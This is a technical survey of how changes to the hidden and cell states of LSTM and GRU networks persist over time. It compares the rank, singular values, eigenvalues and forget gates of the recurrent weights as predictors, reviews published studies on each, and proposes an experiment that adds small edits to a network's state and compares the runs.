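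$$\begin{pmatrix} \delta c_t \\ \delta h_t \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} F_t & G_t \\ M_t F_t & M_t G_t + Q_t \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \delta c_{t-1} \\ \delta h_{t-1} \end{pmatrix}$$

Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, derive the same matrix.

The left column is the gate route. It contains no recurrent weights, and along this route a change to one cell affects only that cell and its hidden unit. The right column is the mixing route, where every term ends in a block of $W_h$. A change to one cell can reach other cells only in two steps, first through its own hidden unit and then through $W_h$.

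During training, the error signal passes back along the same two routes. In *h-detach*, Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues (2018) point out that multiplying out the Jacobians over many steps gives one term for every sequence of routes. A term that uses the mixing route many times contains a product of many recurrent weights. If the weights are large, such terms can be much larger than the term that uses only the gate route.

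Their remedy is to block the error signal through the hidden state at randomly chosen steps, without changing the forward computation. They tested it on an LSTM with 128 units that had to reproduce a series of symbols after a delay. At a delay of 300 steps, ordinary training reached about 82 per cent accuracy at best, while training with blocking reached 100 per cent. LSTMs trained at a delay of 100 steps and tested at 5,000 scored 15 per cent with ordinary training and 42 per cent with a quarter of the signals blocked. The gate route thus seems to carry much of the information needed over long delays, although blocking may also have made training more stable in general.

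### The Jacobian of a GRU

For PyTorch's version of the GRU, the Jacobian is

$$J_t = \mathrm{diag}(z_t) + \mathrm{diag}\big((1-z_t)(1-n_t^2)\big)\Big[\mathrm{diag}(r_t) W_{hn} + \mathrm{diag}\big(s_t r_t(1-r_t)\big) W_{hr}\Big] + \mathrm{diag}\big((h_{t-1}-n_t)z_t(1-z_t)\big) W_{hz}$$

with $s_t = W_{hn}h_{t-1}$. The first term is the gate route, and the others make up the mixing route. Both start from the same vector, so unlike in an LSTM, an edit to the hidden state is on the gate route immediately.

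### What the rank limits

If the stacked recurrent weights $W_h$ have rank $r$, the hidden state has $H - r$ mutually perpendicular directions for which $W_h\,\delta h = 0$. In an LSTM, a change of any size along one of these directions does not affect the gates or the candidate at the next step, so it disappears from the state after one step.

The rank of the recurrent weights does not limit the gate route. When the forget gates are above zero, the left block column of the LSTM's Jacobian has rank $H$. Subtracting $M_t$ times the top block row from the bottom one changes the bottom row to $[0 \;\; Q_t]$, so the full Jacobian has rank $H$ plus the rank of $Q_t$. For example, an LSTM with 1,000 units and an output-gate block $Q_t$ of rank 50 has a joint Jacobian of rank 1,050 out of 2,000.

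The rank also does not determine where the mixing route sends a change. The $r$ input directions stay the same throughout a text, but the diagonal matrices in front of the recurrent blocks change with every word, so the output directions change too. Over several steps, changes along a few input directions can spread to all the cells.

In a GRU, a change to the hidden state that doesn't affect the output of the recurrent weights at one step may affect it at the next. Suppose the recurrent weights of a two-unit GRU respond only to the sum of the units. Adding (1, −1) to the hidden state leaves the sum unchanged, so the weights' output doesn't change. But if the update gates keep 0.9 of the first unit's value and 0.5 of the second's, the change becomes (0.9, −0.5) at the next step. This raises the sum by 0.4, which changes the weights' output.

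Can and colleagues use a version of the GRU that applies the reset gate before the multiplication. This loosens the limit further, because the candidate block's input directions then vary with the reset gate. A stack of rank $r$ can respond to as many as $2r$ directions at one step, and to different directions at the next.

### Same singular values, different persistence

Even without gates, singular values don't determine how long a change lasts. Take a linear network with $h_t = W h_{t-1} + W_x x_t$ and

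$$W = u v^T$$

where $u$ and $v$ have length 1. This matrix has rank 1, and its only nonzero singular value is 1, whatever the angle between $u$ and $v$. It turns a change $\delta$ into $(v \cdot \delta)\,u$, and after $k$ steps the change is

$$W^k \delta = (v \cdot u)^{k-1} (v \cdot \delta)\, u$$

If $v$ is perpendicular to $u$, every change is gone after two steps. If $v \cdot u = 0.95$, a change of length 1 along $v$ becomes a change of length 1 along $u$, then shrinks by 5 per cent per step, halving about every 13.5 steps. If $v \cdot u = 1$, the change along $u$ never shrinks.

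The number $v \cdot u$ is an eigenvalue of $W$. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix multiplies by a number without turning it, and the eigenvalue is that number. Here the eigenvector is $u$. A change along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, where $|\lambda|$ is between 0 and 1, halves in

$$\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln|\lambda|}$$

steps. So the singular value gives the largest stretch in one step, while the eigenvalue gives the rate of decay in the long run.

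For higher ranks, write $W = U \Sigma V^T$, where $\Sigma$ contains the $r$ singular values, and the columns of $V$ and $U$ are the input and output directions. Then

$$W^k = U\,(\Sigma V^T U)^{k-1}\, \Sigma V^T$$

Persistence depends on the small matrix $\Sigma V^T U$, but a published spectrum gives only $\Sigma$. $V^T U$ contains the inner products between input and output directions, which measure how far the output of one step lies along the directions the next step responds to.

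In a nonlinear network, alignment can also determine whether an input has a permanent effect. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic added an external input along the input direction of their rank-one network. When the input and output directions were perpendicular, activity along the output direction grew gradually with the input. When they overlapped enough to create two stable states, a strong input removed one and forced the network into the other. That state is also stable without the input, so the network should stay there when the input stops. A Jacobian can't predict this switch because it describes only small changes.

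### Temporary growth

Eigenvalues can be misleading over short periods. Consider

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^k \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2k \cdot 0.9^{k-1} \\ 0.9^k \end{pmatrix}$$

A change to the second unit grows to nearly eight times its original size after 9 or 10 steps and doesn't fall below its original size until step 44, because the second unit keeps feeding the first while both slowly decay. The eigenvalues alone, both 0.9, would suggest that changes halve in 6.6 steps.

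Such growth requires a non-normal matrix, one that lacks a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. (Eigenvectors may have complex entries, so rotations count as normal.) The singular values of a normal matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so if these are all below 1, every change shrinks at every step. The matrix $uv^T$ is normal only when $u$ and $v$ point in the same or opposite directions. An edit to a network with a non-normal recurrent matrix may have its largest effect many words later, and a test that measures only the next step could miss it.

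### How long the gate route keeps a change

Now take an LSTM with $W_h = 0$ and a unit whose forget gate stays at 0.99. Each step multiplies a change to its cell by 0.99, so the change halves in about 69 steps. That is about five times as long as in the linear network with an inner product of 0.95, although the recurrent rank is zero. The half-life depends strongly on the gate:

| Forget gate | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
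|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps until a change halves | 1 | 6.6 | 69 | 693 |

Gate values vary with the text. If the gate is 0.99 at 19 of every 20 steps and 0.5 at the other, the half-life drops to about 16 steps. The average gate value, 0.966, would give a half-life of about 20 steps, which is too long because averaging understates the effect of a few low values.

Adding weak recurrent weights to this unit can change its half-life considerably. Suppose the unit connects back to its own forget gate, input gate and candidate, but not to its output gate. Its Jacobian then has eigenvalues 0 and $f + mG$, where $m$ and $G$ are the one-unit versions of $M_t$ and $G_t$. If the feedback term $mG$ is −0.05, the second eigenvalue falls from 0.99 to 0.94 and the half-life falls from 69 steps to 11. If $mG$ is +0.005, the half-life rises to 138 steps. Directions with small singular values can therefore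 have a large effect on persistence when forget gates are close to 1.

Can and colleagues worked out how the two routes combine in large GRUs with random, untrained weights. Near the state in which all hidden values are zero, every update gate has the same value $z$ and every reset gate the same value $r$, so the Jacobian reduces to

$$J = z I + (1-z)\, r\, W_{hn}$$

The eigenvalues fill a disc in the complex plane. The gate route sets its centre at $z$, and the mixing route sets its radius at $(1-z)\,r\,a$, where $a$ measures the strength of $W_{hn}$. With $z = 0.9$, $r = 0.5$ and $a = 1$, the eigenvalues have magnitudes between 0.85 and 0.95, giving half-lives of 4 to 14 steps. Truncating $W_{hn}$ to rank 10 in a network of 1,000 units would leave at least 990 eigenvalues at exactly 0.9. Low rank in this state therefore makes nearly all directions fade at the same rate without shortening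 the memory.

The gate route contains no recurrent weights, but $W_h$ helps set the gate values. Can and colleagues found that strengthening the update gate's recurrent weights moves many eigenvalues close to 1. The gates then behave like switches, and a unit whose gate is set to "keep" copies its old value exactly. In the limit of very strong weights and no bias, half of the GRU's eigenvalues are exactly 1. Strengthening the forget gate's recurrent weights in an LSTM had a similar effect. Truncating $W_h$ could therefore alter persistence indirectly, by changing the gate values.

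### Low effective rank after many steps

The Jacobian over many steps is a product of one-step Jacobians. Its exact rank can't exceed that of any factor, and its effective rank is often much lower than theirs, because small differences in how much each step scales different directions compound.

In a hypothetical LSTM with $W_h = 0$, five of the 100 cells have a forget gate of 0.99 and the other 95 have a forget gate of 0.9. Over one step, the cell-to-cell Jacobian is nearly a multiple of the identity, with a participation ratio of 99.8. Over 50 steps, the five slow cells keep 61 per cent of a change to their state, and the others keep about half a per cent. The participation ratio of the 50-step Jacobian is therefore only 5.0, although its exact rank is still 100.

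Tumma and colleagues describe the corresponding effect in a simple network. Without the factor $1 - h_t^2$, the Jacobian over $k$ steps is $W_h^k$, and for large $k$ the largest eigenvalue dominates it. They caution that ignoring this factor becomes less reasonable after training, and is even less reasonable in gated networks.

If every factor is orthogonal, the product keeps its full effective rank over any number of steps, because all its singular values are 1. But in a network whose forget gates vary widely, only a few directions are likely to matter after 50 words. Measuring a low effective rank over that distance would help predict which edits last, but it would not be evidence that $W_h$ has a low effective rank.

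### Singular values and robustness in trained networks

Tumma and colleagues treat a fast fall-off in the singular values as a sign of robustness, but they acknowledge that this applies only to a single point in time. The matrix $uv^T$ has the fastest possible fall-off whether a change to the hidden state vanishes after two steps or takes 13.5 steps to halve. In Hawes and Nolan's track network, removing the directions with small singular values made an error last longer.

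For later steps, Tumma and colleagues therefore rely on two other measures, the spectral radius of the recurrent weights (the size of the largest eigenvalue) and the norm of the product of one-step Jacobians.

They trained 64-unit networks to imitate an expert player of the video game Seaquest, limiting the recurrent weights to rank 1, 5, 16 or 27 or leaving them at full rank. Besides simple networks, LSTMs and GRUs, they tested CfCs, which use a gate to blend the outputs of two simple networks. The main measurements after training were:

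- **LSTMs.** Lower rank went with a smaller spectral radius. At full rank, the error signal lasted much longer than in CfCs.
- **CfCs.** The spectral radius also fell with rank, and was clearly lower than in LSTMs. The largest singular value was lower than in LSTMs or simple networks.
- **Simple networks.** The error signal faded quickly, as in CfCs.
- **GRUs.** For these they report mainly the game scores.

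The LSTM measurement may understate how long a change persists. The printed formula covers only the hidden state, and adds the forget gate as if a change in $h_{t-1}$ came with an equal change in $c_{t-1}$. Multiplying such Jacobians applies the output factor $o_t(1-\tanh^2 c_t)$ at every step, although it should scale a change that stays in the cell only once, when that change reaches the output. With a forget gate of 0.99 and an output factor of 0.45, the formula's gate term leaves 0.03 per cent of a change after 10 steps, instead of the correct 41 per cent. If the code followed the formula, the real gap between LSTMs and CfCs was probably even wider.

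Tumma and colleagues then tested whether the networks could still play when they blurred, brightened or otherwise altered some of the images. These are the scores as a fraction of the expert's score under the same conditions:

| Rank limit | 1 | 5 | 16 | 27 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| LSTM | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| GRU | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
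| CfC | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 1.28 |

Limiting the rank helped the simple network and the LSTM but made little difference to the GRU. The text calls low-rank CfCs the most robust models, but the full-rank CfC has the highest score in the table. Results in a second game, Alien, were erratic. For example, the GRU scored 0.10 at rank 1 and 1.04 at rank 16. On a simulated running robot, the LSTM scored between 0.85 and 0.89 at every rank.

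Shorter memory may explain the cases where low rank did help. Truncating a random orthogonal matrix to rank $r$ leaves its largest singular value at 1, but Tumma and colleagues show that it lowers the spectral radius to about $\sqrt{r/H}$. Their rank-16 networks therefore started with a spectral radius of 0.5, compared with 1 at full rank. They expected short memory to be useful in these games because good moves depend mostly on the last few frames.

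Another of their experiments helps to separate the two explanations. In some networks they fixed a random 80 per cent of the recurrent weights at zero, which lowers the spectral radius but makes the singular values fall off more slowly. If a fast fall-off makes a network robust, this should have hurt the rank-1 networks. The CfC's score dropped from 1.12 to 0.93, but the LSTM's rose from 0.77 to 0.91 and the simple network's from 0.78 to 0.87. Short memory looks like the better explanation for the LSTM and the simple network, at least in Seaquest.

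### Suppression along the strongest directions

A strong recurrent direction can also work against a disturbance. Wan and Rosenbaum (2026), in *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks*, study networks in continuous time that receive a sustained input $x$:

$$\tau\frac{dz}{dt} = -z + Wz + x$$

Here $z$ is the network's state, not an update gate. If $x$ is constant or changes slowly, the state settles near

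$$z = (I - W)^{-1} x$$

In Wan and Rosenbaum's first example, $W$ is $c\,uu^T$ plus a weak random matrix, with $c = -10$. Without the random part, the response to an input along $u$ is $1/(1-c)$, or an eleventh, of the input, while an input perpendicular to $u$ passes through at full size. In the simulation with the random part, the response along $u$ was more than 11 times smaller than the response in a random direction. When the outside input is along $u$, the recurrent input opposes it and almost cancels it. They call this low-rank suppression.

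Their proof requires the network to stay near a stable equilibrium, with no eigenvalue of $W$ close to 1. The network must also be "strongly" low-rank, meaning that a few singular values grow without limit as the network gets larger, while the rest stay moderate and belong to an independent random matrix. Together, these conditions explain the minus sign in the example, because a large positive $c$ would make the activity explode.

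With smaller singular values, a network can amplify inputs along its dominant directions instead of suppressing them. At $c = 0.95$, the formula $1/(1-c)$ gives a twentyfold amplification along $u$. Wan and Rosenbaum also found amplification in simulations with moderate positive values of $c$. Low rank alone therefore doesn't determine whether the network amplifies or suppresses these inputs.

In the second example, the strong part is $c\,uv^T$ with $u$ and $v$ perpendicular. The singular values are the same as before, but there is no large eigenvalue. An input along $v$ produces a strong response along $u$, and nothing cancels it. When the input varied equally in all directions, more than 40 per cent of the variance in the response lay along a single direction, with less than 2 per cent along any other.

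This second network also has a suppressed input, but the suppression depends on the input's exact direction. If we again leave out the random part, an input $u$ gives a response of the same size, while $u + 0.1v$ gives a response of only $0.1v$. The small component along $v$ produces a recurrent input of $-u$, which cancels the $u$ component. An edit that points only roughly along $u$ would probably not be suppressed.

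More generally, Wan and Rosenbaum prove that the response can collapse onto a few directions only if the alignment matrix $V^T U$ has a singular value close to zero. They could not prove that such a singular value always causes a collapse, although all their simulations agreed with this.

They tested no LSTMs or GRUs, and their first example does not directly apply to networks that update in discrete steps. An Elman network with an eigenvalue of −10 would multiply a small change along the corresponding eigenvector by −10 at every step. A GRU is closer to their setting because its update gate lets it move only part of the way towards the candidate at each step. Near the zero state, with open reset gates and $W_{hn} = -10\,uu^T$, the eigenvalue along $u$ is $z - 10(1-z)$, where $z$ is the update gate. This is stable when $z$ is above about 0.82. At $z = 0.99$ the eigenvalue is 0.89, so an edit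 along $u$ halves in about 6 steps, while an edit orthogonal to $u$ takes about 69. Edits therefore fade fastest in the only direction with a nonzero singular value.

Finding the suppressed directions in a trained network would require the state Jacobian as well as the weights. Wan and Rosenbaum demonstrated this with a model of an epidemic among 637 high school students. They used the dominant output direction of the Jacobian at equilibrium to find an input whose effect was less than a tenth of a random input's. When they took the direction from the contact matrix instead, they found no suppression. In an LSTM or GRU, the Jacobian also changes with every word, so the suppressed directions could change within a text.

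## Experiments on which changes persist in trained networks

Most experiments on persistence follow the effect of a word instead of an artificial edit to the state. The two are closely related because a change caused by a word passes through the same Jacobians as an edit would. The experiments compare persistence with different factors, but rarely with the rank of $W_h$.

### Gradients with respect to earlier words

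Verwimp, Van hamme and colleagues (2018), in *State Gradients for RNN Memory Analysis*, trained an LSTM language model with 256 units on Penn Treebank, with each word represented by 64 numbers. They then computed how the cell state depends on the word $\tau$ steps earlier:

$$G_{t,\tau} = \frac{\partial c_t}{\partial e_{t-\tau}}$$

where $e_{t-\tau}$ is the vector for that word. They averaged this 256 by 64 matrix over all positions in a text and computed the singular values of the average. A large singular value means that a change to the word vector along the corresponding direction still has a strong effect on the cell state after $\tau$ steps. The largest singular value dropped sharply over about five words, but some effect remained after more than 20. The sum of the singular values fell faster than the largest one, so the memory narrowed to fewer directions as the delay grew.

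*State Gradients for Analyzing Memory in LSTM Language Models*, the longer follow-up by Verwimp, Van hamme and Wambacq (preprint, January 2020), rescales the word vectors so that the vocabulary varies equally in all directions. Without this step, a property that separates word vectors by a large distance can have a small gradient even if the network remembers it well. After rescaling, the five largest singular values made up nearly all of the sum of the 64 singular values at delays above 40 words.

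This effective rank is low, but it describes a product of more than 40 Jacobians. Verwimp and colleagues did not measure the spectrum of $W_h$ itself. Differences between forget gates alone can cause such narrowing. Averaging may also lower the count. If a word pushes the state one way in half its contexts and the opposite way in the other half, the effects cancel in the average even though the network retains the word in both cases.

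The narrowing also depended on the amount of training data. A 512-unit LSTM trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia spread its memory over more directions than the same design trained on 2 million words. The memory of the model trained on more data stopped narrowing after about 10 words. Its largest singular value also decayed faster, although its test perplexity was better, at 42 compared with 112. A count of five directions from a small Penn Treebank model may therefore be too low for a better-trained model.

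Training lengthened the LSTM's memory. The largest singular value shrank exponentially in a network with random weights, but more slowly than exponentially in the trained network. Small random weights and biases leave every forget gate near 0.5, so a change to the cell state roughly halves at each step, and about one part in a trillion remains after 40 steps. The random network's recurrent weights have a high effective rank, so a high rank isn't enough for a long memory.

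Verwimp and colleagues also compared designs with the same number of units. The effect of a word was largest in the LSTM's cell state, smaller in the GRU's hidden state, and smallest in the LSTM's hidden state. The GRU's memory decayed slightly more slowly than the LSTM's and narrowed more slowly. Verwimp and colleagues suggest that the LSTM can be more selective because its input and forget gates are separate, whereas a GRU unit has to give up old content to take in new content. In a simple recurrent network, the largest singular value fell below $10^{-10}$ after 20 words. But this network had barely learned the task, with a test perplexity of 648 compared with 104 for the LSTM and 108 for the GRU, so the result is weak evidence of what a well-trained simple network would retain.

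### Which words the language model remembers

In the 2018 measurements, pronouns had the largest immediate effect on the cell state, followed by nouns and verbs. In the follow-up, which used rescaled word vectors, nouns and verbs came first, then adjectives, while pronouns dropped to about the level of adverbs. Conjunctions, prepositions and determiners such as "the" had the smallest effect. The follow-up also changed the training setup, so the rescaling may not fully explain the new order. Still, whether two changes count as "equal-sized" depends on the units used to measure them.

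Rare words had larger and longer-lasting effects than common ones. Verwimp and colleagues fitted an exponential curve, $a e^{-b\tau}$, to the largest singular value for each word. The decay rate $b$ was 0.66 for "the" and 0.11 for "congressional", so the effect halves in about one word for "the" and about six for "congressional". Among words that occur fewer than 10 times in the training text, 76 per cent had a decay rate of 0.2 or less, or a half-life of at least 3.5 words.

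The same matrix $W_h$ processes both words, so the difference must come from the direction in which each word moves the state, the gate values it sets, and the words that usually follow it.

An artificial task showed an even clearer dependence on context. Each sequence alternated between a single new symbol and 15 copies of the symbol that appeared alone in the previous round, as in A, fifteen Bs, C, fifteen As. An LSTM with 50 units learned this almost perfectly. The effect of a single symbol on the cell state first declined, then grew again as the time to reproduce it neared, and dropped to a low level after 32 steps, when the task no longer required it. A fixed decay rate could not produce this recovery, and a test that stopped after five steps would have missed it.

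### Slow directions in sentiment models

Eigenvalues of the state Jacobian predict persistence more directly. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained LSTMs, GRUs and two other recurrent designs to label reviews as positive or negative in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019). For each network they searched for fixed points, which are states that hardly change when the input is zero. They found about 500 per network, and in nearly all cases these lay along a line.

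The position of the network's state on this line records the balance of positive and negative words so far. "Amazing" moves the state one way and "horrible" the other, while neutral words barely move it. The state soon returns to the line if pushed off it, but a push along the line lasts. This arrangement is called a line attractor.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at each fixed point and converted them to time constants:

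$$\tau = \frac{1}{\left|\ln|\lambda|\right|}$$

A change with time constant $\tau$ shrinks to 37 per cent of its size in $\tau$ steps, so its half-life is $0.69\tau$. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100. Changes along all the other directions faded faster. The average review has about 175 words, so only a few directions can carry information from the beginning to the end.

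Each eigenvalue comes with two vectors. After $k$ steps, a small change $\delta$ has become

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\,(\ell_a \cdot \delta)\, r_a$$

The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ determines how much of the change enters the slow direction, and the right eigenvector $r_a$ is the direction in which it then remains. In a non-normal network the two can be very different. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

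The lasting direction is $r = (1, 0)$, which has an eigenvalue of 1. Adding (1, 0) to the state leaves a permanent change of length 1. Adding (0, 1) leaves a permanent change of length 4, because the second unit keeps adding to the first as its own value decays. These two lengths are the entries of the left eigenvector, $\ell = (1, 4)$. An edit of a given size therefore leaves the largest permanent change when it is added along $\ell$, although that change appears along $r$.

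In the sentiment networks, the overlap between the left eigenvector $\ell_1$ and a word's immediate effect on the state was, as expected, near zero for neutral words and opposite in sign for positive and negative ones. The right eigenvector pointed along the line of fixed points. So the left eigenvector predicted which changes last, and its eigenvalue predicted for how long.

In Maheswaranathan and colleagues' networks, two or three principal components accounted for about 90 per cent of the variance in the hidden states, but they did not report the rank of the recurrent weights. The networks may still have needed many directions in their recurrent weights, as Schuessler and colleagues' film review LSTM did.

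The prediction has limits even for this task. The linear approximation was off by about 10 per cent after one step, and the errors accumulated. Over whole reviews, the linear version classified much less accurately than the real LSTM. The time constants also describe a network with zero input, but each word of a real review changes the gates. Nobody in this study changed the state in the middle of a review and timed how long the change lasted.

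A language model probably has more slow directions than a sentiment model. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), a network that sorts text into $N$ categories typically stores its evidence in $N-1$ dimensions, so it needs only one to separate positive reviews from negative ones. A language model chooses among thousands of words and has to track both grammar and topic, though some of this information needs to last only briefly. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), a GRU trained on an artificial version of the sentiment task had one eigenvalue very close to 1, for the running total of sentiment. It had faster-decaying directions for "extremely", which affected only the next word, and "not", which affected the next four.

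### Forget gates as predictors

For LSTM language models, a simpler prediction uses the forget gates alone. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, estimate the time constant of each unit as

$$T = -\frac{1}{\ln \bar f}$$

where $\bar f$ is the unit's average forget gate over a test text. Their derivation ignores the recurrent weights, so it covers only the gate route. It also tends to overestimate the time constant when the gate values vary.

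The statistical dependence between two words in natural text falls off as a power of the distance between them, which is eventually slower than exponential decay. The memory of a single unit with a constant forget gate decays exponentially, but many units with different time constants can together approximate a power law. Mahto and colleagues derived the distribution of time constants this requires, which has many fast units and a long tail of slow ones. The time constants of an LSTM trained on Penn Treebank came close to this distribution. When they trained the same design on artificial text in which each word depended only on the previous one, the time constants clustered around a single short value.

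To test the gates, they then took an LSTM with the same layer sizes as the AWD-LSTM and fixed the forget and input gate biases in its first two layers before training. They gave first-layer units time constants of 3 or 4 words. In the second layer, 80 per cent of the units had time constants below 20 words, and the rest had time constants ranging up to thousands of words.

| Words in Penn Treebank test text | Ordinary LSTM, perplexity | Fixed time constants, perplexity |
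|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 training occurrences | 6.82 | 6.84 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 27.77 | 27.14 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 184.19 | 176.11 |
| Fewer than 100 | 2,252.50 | 2,100.89 |
| All words | 61.40 | 59.69 |

The improvement was largest for rare words, which presumably depend more on distant context. This is fairly good evidence that gate values affect useful memory, but perplexity is only an indirect measure of persistence. The fixed biases set the gates' baseline values, but the recurrent and input weights could still change those values with every word.

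*Slower is Better* (2021) describes a more drastic change, a forget gate that makes the cell state decay as a power law instead of exponentially. The modified LSTM could learn dependencies over hundreds of steps. In both cases the researchers lengthened the useful memory by changing the gates, without trying to control the rank of $W_h$.

### Timing individual units

Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, measured persistence directly from unit activity rather than with a formula. They used a public LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units and took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, each with two parts joined by a comma and "and". They gave the model the second part after either the original first part or one of 30 unrelated passages. Since the words in the second part were identical, any difference in a unit's activity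 came from the earlier context. They recorded how many words it took for this difference to halve.

About 70 per cent of the units in the upper layer had a timescale below 3 words, and only about 13 per cent had one above 7 words. A character-level LSTM with 1,024 units in its top layer showed a similar pattern, with fewer than 15 per cent of the units above 10 characters and the slowest at 50.

Chien and colleagues then compared these timescales with the recurrent weights, so their study comes closest to testing $W_h$ as a predictor. For each unit, they counted unusually large weights leading to the layer's input and forget gates. Slower units had more of them, with a correlation of 0.24 in the character model and 0.31 in the word model, where it accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation in timescales. The relationship did not appear in a smaller LSTM with 100 units per layer (correlation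 −0.05) or in a GRU (−0.10). The GRU result is weaker evidence because the model had a perplexity of 118 and was probably undertrained.

Large outgoing weights can lower the effective rank of the stack, but counting them does not measure it. Effective rank is computed from the singular values, which, unlike the count, do not depend on the choice of axes. A correlation between large outgoing weights and slow units also does not show that the weights make the units slow. A unit that holds useful information for a long time may acquire strong connections during training because that information is useful to other units.

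How long a change lasted also depended strongly on punctuation. When Chien and colleagues separated the two parts with a full stop instead of a comma and "and", most units had a timescale near zero. The full stop apparently cleared most of what the network had stored about the previous sentence. The weights were the same in both cases, so $W_h$ alone does not determine how long a change will last in a particular text.

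### Rank reduction and short-term memory

*Parameter Compression of Recurrent Neural Networks and Degradation of Short-term Memory* (Cox, 2016) measured how reducing the rank of the recurrent weights affects a network's short-term memory. Cox trained a simple recurrent network and a minimal gated unit, a simplified GRU with a single gate, to reproduce eight random bits after a delay of 0 to 30 steps. Both networks had 100 hidden units. He then truncated the recurrent weights to every rank and tested each version without further training.

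His explanation of the expected loss starts from a linear network. If truncation changes the weights from $W_h$ to $W_h + E$, the error in the state after $k$ steps is approximately

$$(W_h + E)^k x - W_h^k x \approx k\,E\,W_h^{k-1} x$$

The error should therefore grow in proportion to the delay and the size of the change in the weights. The formula is simplified as if the order of $E$ and $W_h$ did not matter; the correct first-order result has $k$ terms, one for each step at which the error can enter. For example, a unit that multiplies a stored number by 1 at each step keeps it unchanged. If truncation lowers the factor to 0.99, the number shrinks by 26 per cent after 30 steps, close to the 30 per cent that the formula predicts.

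The simple network followed this pattern well. For moderate cuts, down to a rank of about 64, its error grew roughly in proportion to the delay and to the weight error. After deeper cuts, the error levelled off almost immediately. The gated network was less sensitive at short delays, and its range of moderate cuts extended down to a rank of 37. Cox suggests that the gated network's cell can hold information for a while without passing it repeatedly through the reduced-rank weights.

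In these networks, the rank kept after truncation and the delay together predicted memory. But the weight error was easier to compare across the two designs, because the same error corresponded to a different rank in each. The directions he removed were also far from negligible. At rank 39, the simple network's weight error was 0.07. If this is the root-mean-square error per entry, the 61 discarded singular values had a typical size of 0.9, so those directions had been passing on changes at nearly full strength.

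He also truncated 500-unit language models trained on Shakespeare. The input weights tolerated about twice as much rank reduction as the recurrent weights. When Winata and colleagues made severe cuts to the AWD-LSTM, by contrast, cutting the input weights did far more damage than cutting the recurrent weights. The models differ too much in design and depth to identify the reason. In a third task, classifying handwritten digits from 28 successive lines of pixels, he cut both ranks about sixfold and kept 98.5 per cent accuracy. How far the ranks could be cut therefore depended on the task, as one would expect if it depends on how long the network has to retain information.

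### How many past inputs the state can separate

Dobson and Ragni (2026), in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, consider all past inputs together. They place the derivatives of the current state with respect to every earlier input side by side:

$$\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_1}\;\; \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_2}\;\; \cdots\;\; \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}\right]$$

The stable rank of this input-to-state Jacobian measures how evenly past inputs affect different directions of the state. If inputs from many steps push the state in similar directions, the stable rank is low, and the timing of each input is hard to recover from the state.

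The experiments used networks with 200 units, run for 100 steps. In an untrained simple network, the stable rank soon levelled off far below 200, and only the last few inputs had much effect. In a network with orthogonal recurrent weights, the effect of old inputs did not shrink, but the stable rank still levelled off well below 200. Both types failed to learn the adding problem, in which a network has to sum two marked numbers from a long list.

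An orthogonal $W_h$ can have a much higher stable rank than the input-to-state Jacobian. The orthogonal matrix has a stable rank of 200, but a calculation for a linear network with random orthogonal weights and a single input channel gives the Jacobian a stable rank of only about 40 after very many steps. The Jacobian's rank is lower because the input overlaps unequally with the eigenvectors of $W_h$, and the best-aligned pair receives about five times the average energy. No change ever fades in this network, so a low stable rank can mean that inputs overlap in the state, even when all of them persist.

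To avoid the overlap, Dobson and Ragni built a network that shifts its contents forward by one block of units at each step, like a queue, and puts each new input in the first block. The stable rank of its input-to-state Jacobian grew steadily with the number of inputs. The network also learned to repeat 10 symbols after delays of 100 and 250 steps, while the orthogonal network came close only briefly at 100 and never succeeded at 250.

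This queue is an extreme case for every predictor of persistence. With 100 blocks and no squashing function, a change to the first block survives at full size for 99 steps and disappears at the next. All the nonzero singular values of the recurrent matrix are 1, and all of its eigenvalues are 0. One can't tell from the singular values when the change will disappear, or from the eigenvalues that it lasts at all.

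Dobson and Ragni leave gated networks to future work. Gating could change the result considerably, since an LSTM can store inputs from different steps in different cells by opening its input gates at different times.

### What a direct test would need

None of these studies measured both the rank of $W_h$ and the persistence of changes in the same large LSTM or GRU. Cox measured both in networks of 100 units, and Tumma and colleagues compared rank with the decay of error signals in networks of 64 units. Chien and colleagues studied a larger language model but compared timescales with individual weights.

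The 650-unit LSTM from their study would be a good place to start, because its weights are public and its unit timescales are known. Using the AWD-LSTM, with 1,150 units in its larger layers, would connect the result to the truncation experiments. In either model, the basic experiment is to run the network on the same text twice, add a small vector to one layer's state at some position in one of the runs, and compare the two.

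The edits need to be in the same part of the state. $W_h$ acts on the hidden state and the forget gates act on the cell state, so comparing a hidden-state edit along a singular direction with a cell edit to a slow unit would mostly compare the two parts of the state. A change $\delta$ to the cell state changes the hidden state by $M_t\,\delta$, where $M_t$ is the diagonal matrix of output factors in the LSTM's Jacobian. One can therefore use the singular directions of $W_h \bar M$, where $\bar M$ is the average of $M_t$ over a sample of text, and make all the main edits in the cell state:

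| Type of edit | Directions |
|---|---|
| Top singular | Ten input directions of $W_h \bar M$ with the largest singular values |
| Bottom singular | Ten input directions with the smallest singular values |
| Random | Ten random directions |
| Slow Jacobian | Ten directions with the largest average effect after 20 steps |
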